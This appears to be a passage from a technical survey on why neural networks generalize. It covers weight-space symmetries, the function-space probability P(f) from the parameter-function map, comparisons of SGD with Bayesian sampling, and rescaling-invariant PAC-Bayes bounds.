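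Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, some weight settings have no hidden symmetries. Their experiments with randomly initialized networks suggest that such settings become more common as the width and the number of inputs grow, but rarer as the network gets deeper. Width can help because a unit with more incoming weights is less likely to have weights and a bias that are all positive, which would keep it always active, or all negative, which would keep it inactive. But the experiments tested networks before training, and training can switch units off or make them redundant.

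Other activation functions can leave much larger gaps between orbits and functions. Dong and Cheng study networks whose units square their inputs, so that the output is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ · x)² over the hidden units. This output depends only on the symmetric matrix

Q = Σ aᵢ wᵢ wᵢᵀ.

With 4 inputs and 20 hidden units, the network has 100 weights. Quotienting by rescaling removes 20 dimensions and leaves 80, but Q has only 10 independent entries, so the quotient still has 70 more dimensions than the set of functions. For this network, using the entries of Q as coordinates avoids the problem, because they determine the function.

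## Function space: measuring what the network computes

In a network of squaring units, the entries of Q determine the function, so one can measure sets of functions without listing the symmetries that connect their weights. Random sampling extends this idea to any network: draw weights from a prior, record what the network computes, and repeat. The function-space measure of a function f is the probability of getting f in a single draw,

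P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] ρ(w) dw.

Here ρ is the prior density, and M(w) is the function the network computes with weights w. The bracket equals 1 if this function is f and 0 otherwise. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) introduced the name "parameter-function map" for M.

The integral for P(f) includes every weight vector that computes f, so it covers all rescaled and permuted copies of a solution, as well as the copies due to hidden symmetries, which the quotient does not remove. Defining P(f) doesn't require choosing a representative or knowing how many copies there are. Each weight vector drawn computes exactly one function, so the probabilities of all functions add up to 1 and none can be infinite.

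For the two-weight network, P(f) comes from the distribution of the product p = w1 w2. Under a Gaussian prior with variance σ², the density of p is K₀(|p|/σ²)/(πσ²), where K₀ is the Bessel function used to calculate the strip's probability. With σ² = 1, the product lies within 0.2 of 1 with probability 0.054. This is twice the probability of the strip around (1, 1), because it also includes the strip around (−1, −1). The weights (1, 1), (3, 1/3) and (−10, −0.1) give the same function, so P(f) is the same for all three.

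Any exact value of p has probability zero, so getting a nonzero probability for a network with real-valued outputs requires either a tolerance or coarser outputs. If only the sign of the output matters, the two-weight network can compute just two functions, one that keeps the sign of x and one that reverses it. Each has probability 1/2, whatever σ is.

### Estimating P(f)

Direct sampling works for very small problems. A Boolean function of seven inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, such functions. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, drew 10^8 random weight settings for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions have probabilities so far above the average that 10^8 draws are enough to measure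 them. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice.

The frequent functions are simple. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes an upper limit on P(f) of roughly 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants and K measures how hard the list of the function's outputs is to compress. K is small for a function that returns 0 on every input and large for one with random outputs.

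Direct sampling fails for image classifiers, because even the most probable functions are too rare. Researchers instead use the limit of infinitely wide layers, in which the network's outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. This limit is called a Gaussian process. The architecture, the inputs and the variances of the prior determine the covariance matrix. A two-class network assigns labels by the sign of its output, so P(f) is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a particular pattern of signs. For two images whose outputs have correlation r, the probability that both outputs are positive is

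1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

This probability is 0.25 for uncorrelated outputs and 0.43 for a correlation of 0.9, so similar images tend to get the same label before training. No such formula exists for hundreds of images, so researchers use an approximation called expectation propagation.

The infinite-width limit can be inaccurate for narrow networks. Suppose we add hidden units to the two-weight network, sum the products w1 w2 over the units, and keep the variance of the sum at 1. With infinitely many units, the sum is Gaussian and lies within 0.2 of 1 with probability 0.097, compared with 0.054 for one unit.

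### Flatness compared with P(f)

Zhang and colleagues tested whether P(f) predicts test error better than flatness does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 training images and 1,000 test images from MNIST. They also trained the same kind of network and a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to tell cars from cats, using 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10.

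To get solutions of varying quality, they added wrongly labelled images to the training set, as Huang and colleagues had done. The number of extra images ranged from zero to the size of the original training set. Every network still classified the original images correctly, but those trained on more wrong labels did worse on the test set. They defined sharpness as the largest rise in loss inside a small box around the weights, divided by one plus the loss, and flatness as its inverse. They estimated P(f) with Gaussian processes, treating a function as the list of labels the network assigns to all training and test images.

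With ordinary SGD, the logarithm of P(f) followed test accuracy closely. Flatness also correlated with accuracy, but with much more scatter. Training the smaller network with Adam, a common variant of SGD, or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for flat regions, hardly changed test accuracy or its relation to P(f), but the correlation between flatness and accuracy broke down. For ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened that correlation less.

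They tested rescaling during a long training run on MNIST. The network first fitted all its training images at epoch 140. After that, its cross-entropy loss kept falling and its sharpness decreased, but its labels and P(f) stayed the same. At epoch 639, they multiplied one layer's weights by 5.9 and divided the next layer's by 5.9. Sharpness jumped immediately, but P(f) did not change because the network still computed the same function. The steep gradients then pushed the network off its solution for a few steps, and P(f) rose briefly before training returned to nearly the same function. In a run with a factor of 5, sharpness also jumped, but training did not leave the solution.

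P(f) is unaffected by rescaling by definition, so the more informative result is that it still correlated with test accuracy after the optimizer changed. But the wrong labels produced most of the spread in accuracy, so the experiment shows that P(f) can indicate how much bad data a network has memorized. It doesn't show that P(f) can rank networks that differ by a percentage point after ordinary training. The Gaussian processes also describe infinitely wide networks, whereas the smaller network had only 40 units per layer.

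A high P(f) suggests good generalization only when comparing functions that fit the same training data. In the Boolean system, the most probable functions return the same output for every input, which is useless for most tasks. Fan and colleagues make a similar point about volume in weight space, noting that solutions from small training sets occupy large volumes in their own loss landscapes but generalize poorly.

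### Whether SGD finds functions in proportion to P(f)

If we keep only the draws that classify every training example correctly, P(f) becomes a Bayesian posterior. A function that fits the training set S has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. If SGD finds each function with about its posterior probability, the volume hypothesis holds in function space.

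Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two probabilities directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Their main experiment used networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd. They defined a function as the list of labels a network gave to 100 test images, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained a million networks from different random starting points and drew a million samples from the Gaussian-process posterior.

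A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior, and the two probabilities of each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The SGD runs and posterior samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The two probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional networks on clothing images, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for several variants of SGD.

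The agreement on 913 functions is less striking than it looks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly the product of separate probabilities for 100 images. If SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same few images, their probabilities for hundreds of functions will also agree. The researchers also could not measure how often SGD finds functions with high test error, because no such functions appeared in their runs. They conjecture that these functions are as rare under SGD as under the posterior.

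The result also relies on wide networks, and Pakman and colleagues object that such approximations do not directly apply to finite, practical ones. Their own experiments with weights of +1 or −1 avoid the approximation. The table gives the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points, between SGD and the typical weight setting that fits the training data:

| Dataset and network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
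|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD was better in every case. The gap narrowed mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, it shrank in only three of the six rows and grew in the other three by at most 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between SGD runs. With full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, the gap shrank in five of the six cases over the same range. If the gap keeps shrinking with more images, that could explain why Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found almost no gap with 10,000 images. But the two results are hard to compare, because their task had two classes instead of ten and their networks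 had continuous weights.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, found a difference in the other direction. On four tasks, networks with the weight settings that make up most of the low-loss volume generally did better on test data than networks trained with SGD. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports a larger advantage in narrower networks.

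Width can also make random sampling useless, as in the matrix factorizations of Alexander and colleagues, where the task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements of it. As the layers get wider, the entries of a randomly drawn product matrix become independent Gaussians, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. In their experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, gradient descent with linear or tanh units still did well at every width. Wide image classifiers avoid this problem because their outputs on similar images are correlated before training. Whether P(f) favours good solutions therefore depends on the architecture and how it matches the data.

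Pakman and colleagues argue that solutions that generalize have a large volume because random weights favour simple functions. They also argue that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data, which the training set alone does not determine. They therefore don't regard volume as an explanation in itself. On this view, we would still need to explain why the architecture favours simple functions and why real data are simple enough for this to help.

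### A PAC-Bayes bound that ignores rescaling

P(f) also has a direct connection to guarantees on test error. Zhang and colleagues use a bound that David McAllester published in 1998. For any probability distribution over functions chosen before seeing the training data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples has an error of at most

(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

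With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 23.6% for a function with P(f) = 10^−50 and at most 46.7% for one with P(f) = 10^−100. The bound explains why the logarithm of P(f) is a natural predictor, but Zhang and colleagues say that the close correlation in their experiments still lacks a proper theoretical explanation.

PAC-Bayes bounds of the kind that Dziugaite and Roy used replace ln(1/P(f)) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a distribution Q over trained weights and a prior P. This divergence depends on the representative. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, illustrate the problem with the ReLU version of the two-weight network, w2 max(0, w1 x). They give each weight in Q a standard deviation equal to its size. If Q is centered on (1, 1) and the prior is a standard Gaussian, multiplying w1 by α and dividing w2 by α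 changes the KL divergence to

α² + 1/α² − 1.

The divergence is 1 nat at α = 1, 8.1 nats at α = 3 and 99 nats at α = 10, though Q produces exactly the same functions each time.

Measuring the divergence between distributions over functions instead of weights removes this dependence and never increases the divergence. Suppose a network has four weight settings, two of which compute function A and two function B, and the prior gives each setting a probability of 1/4. If Q always picks the first setting for A, its KL divergence from the prior is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The prior gives function A a total probability of 1/2, so the divergence over functions is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In general, merging outcomes cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, a fact called the data processing inequality. If every draw from Q computes the same function f, the divergence over functions is ln(1/P(f)),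 the term in McAllester's bound.

Rouchouse and colleagues regard the divergence between functions as ideal but say it is intractable, so they use an intermediate description of the network. It lists the product of the weights along every path from input to output, together with the sign of each weight. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves these products unchanged, because it multiplies the incoming weight on each path through the unit by some factor and divides the outgoing weight by the same factor. They proved that standard KL-based bounds remain valid with this description. The divergence between these descriptions is at most the divergence between weights, but it can be larger than the divergence between functions because it still treats permuted copies of a network as different.

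Even this intermediate divergence is too hard to compute, because the product of two Gaussian weights is not Gaussian and different paths share weights. Rouchouse and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on it. They give each hidden unit a rescaling factor and choose the factors that minimize the ordinary KL divergence between weights. As in the proof by Laurent and colleagues for the shortest weight vector, the problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors, so adjusting one unit at a time converges to the unique minimum.

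The best factor for each unit satisfies the same relation as the most probable part of an orbit under a Gaussian prior, but with the squared lengths of the incoming and outgoing weights replaced by their averages under Q.

They tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. Rescaling typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the error bound to about half, since the bound grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. Some bounds fell from above 100%, where they are uninformative, to below it.

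Much of this gain may come from a poor initial choice of Q. In the MNIST experiments, every weight had a standard deviation of 1 under the prior and 0.03 under Q. For a unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, all close to zero after training, the KL divergence is about 2,390 nats, nearly all because Q is much narrower than the prior. Rescaling by 10 widens Q to 0.3 for the incoming weights and narrows it to 0.003 for the outgoing ones. This reduces the divergence by 774 × ln 10, or about 1,780 nats, before accounting for the larger incoming weights. Choosing a wider Q for the first layer could give a similar reduction without using the symmetry, if the network tolerates that much noise. Comparing against a Q optimized separately for each weight would show how much the rescaling itself contributes.

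### What remains a choice

The prior still affects P(f), but in some networks its width does not. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases multiplies its outputs by 2^L, which changes no labels. P(f) for labels is therefore the same for every width of the prior, even if the prior has a different width in each layer. In networks with biases, the prior's width can affect P(f), but Mingard, Rees and colleagues report that P(f) barely changes.

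Tanh networks behave differently. Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer tanh network on the Boolean problem. They trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. With the wider prior, the network made many more errors when the correct function was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that this did not prevent the errors. Since training also started from the wider distribution, the experiment supports using the initialization distribution as the prior.

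The variances can also affect the comparison with SGD. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, a Gaussian process with lower variances was a much worse match for the functions that a variant of SGD found.

Comparing functions also requires choosing the inputs to compare them on. MNIST images have 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible inputs, too many to check. If functions are compared on the test images, two networks that agree on all of them count as the same function even if they disagree elsewhere. Adding inputs can split one function into several, which lowers P(f) and can change rankings. For example, w2 max(0, w1 x) outputs zero at x = 1 with probability 1/2, and is positive or negative there with probability 1/4 each, so zero looks like the most probable function. But half of the networks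 that output zero at x = 1 have a positive output at x = −1, and the other half have a negative one. With both inputs, there are four functions, each with probability 1/4.

The third choice is how close two outputs must be to count as equal. Comparing only the predicted labels treats a network that is 51% confident the same as one that is 99% confident. A numerical tolerance makes more sense for language models, because their next-word probabilities matter even when the most likely word stays the same. The result then depends on both the tolerance and the scale of the inputs. In the two-weight network, allowing an error of 0.2 at x = 1 gives the correct function a probability of 0.054. Allowing the same error at x = 10 reduces this to 0.005, because the product of the weights must then be within 0.02 of 1.

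A tolerance on the training loss can also affect the conclusions. In their theorem about wide networks, Alexander and colleagues fix the tolerance first and then increase the width. They point out that the theorem does not rule out good generalization if the tolerance is small enough for each width.

For large models, the main obstacle is computation. Scherlis and Belrose measured a star-shaped neighbourhood for Pythia 31M. Its true probability is a lower limit on the function-space measure with the same prior, inputs and tolerance, and nobody knows how much of that measure lies outside the neighbourhood.

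### Giving up the geometry of weight space

P(f) does not show where the weights that compute f are or how they are connected. In the two-weight network, it counts the strips around (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together, although no low-loss path joins them. A function could have a high P(f) because the weights that compute it fill a huge number of tiny, separate regions, each hard to find by training.

This loss of information is justified when predicting test error. Networks at (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) make the same predictions on every input, so a quantity that differs between them cannot determine how well they generalize. The experiments with Adam support this, since changing the optimizer changed flatness but hardly changed test accuracy.

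Predicting which function training will find is a different problem, because each gradient step depends on the current weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that P(f) still largely determines the result, because it varies over so many orders of magnitude that differences in how easily training reaches each function matter less. The experiments with 10,000 digit images fit this argument, but in Pakman and colleagues' experiments with 30 images, SGD beat the typical solution by 17 to 27 percentage points. P(f) alone cannot explain why those networks generalize, so one has to study the path training takes through weight space.
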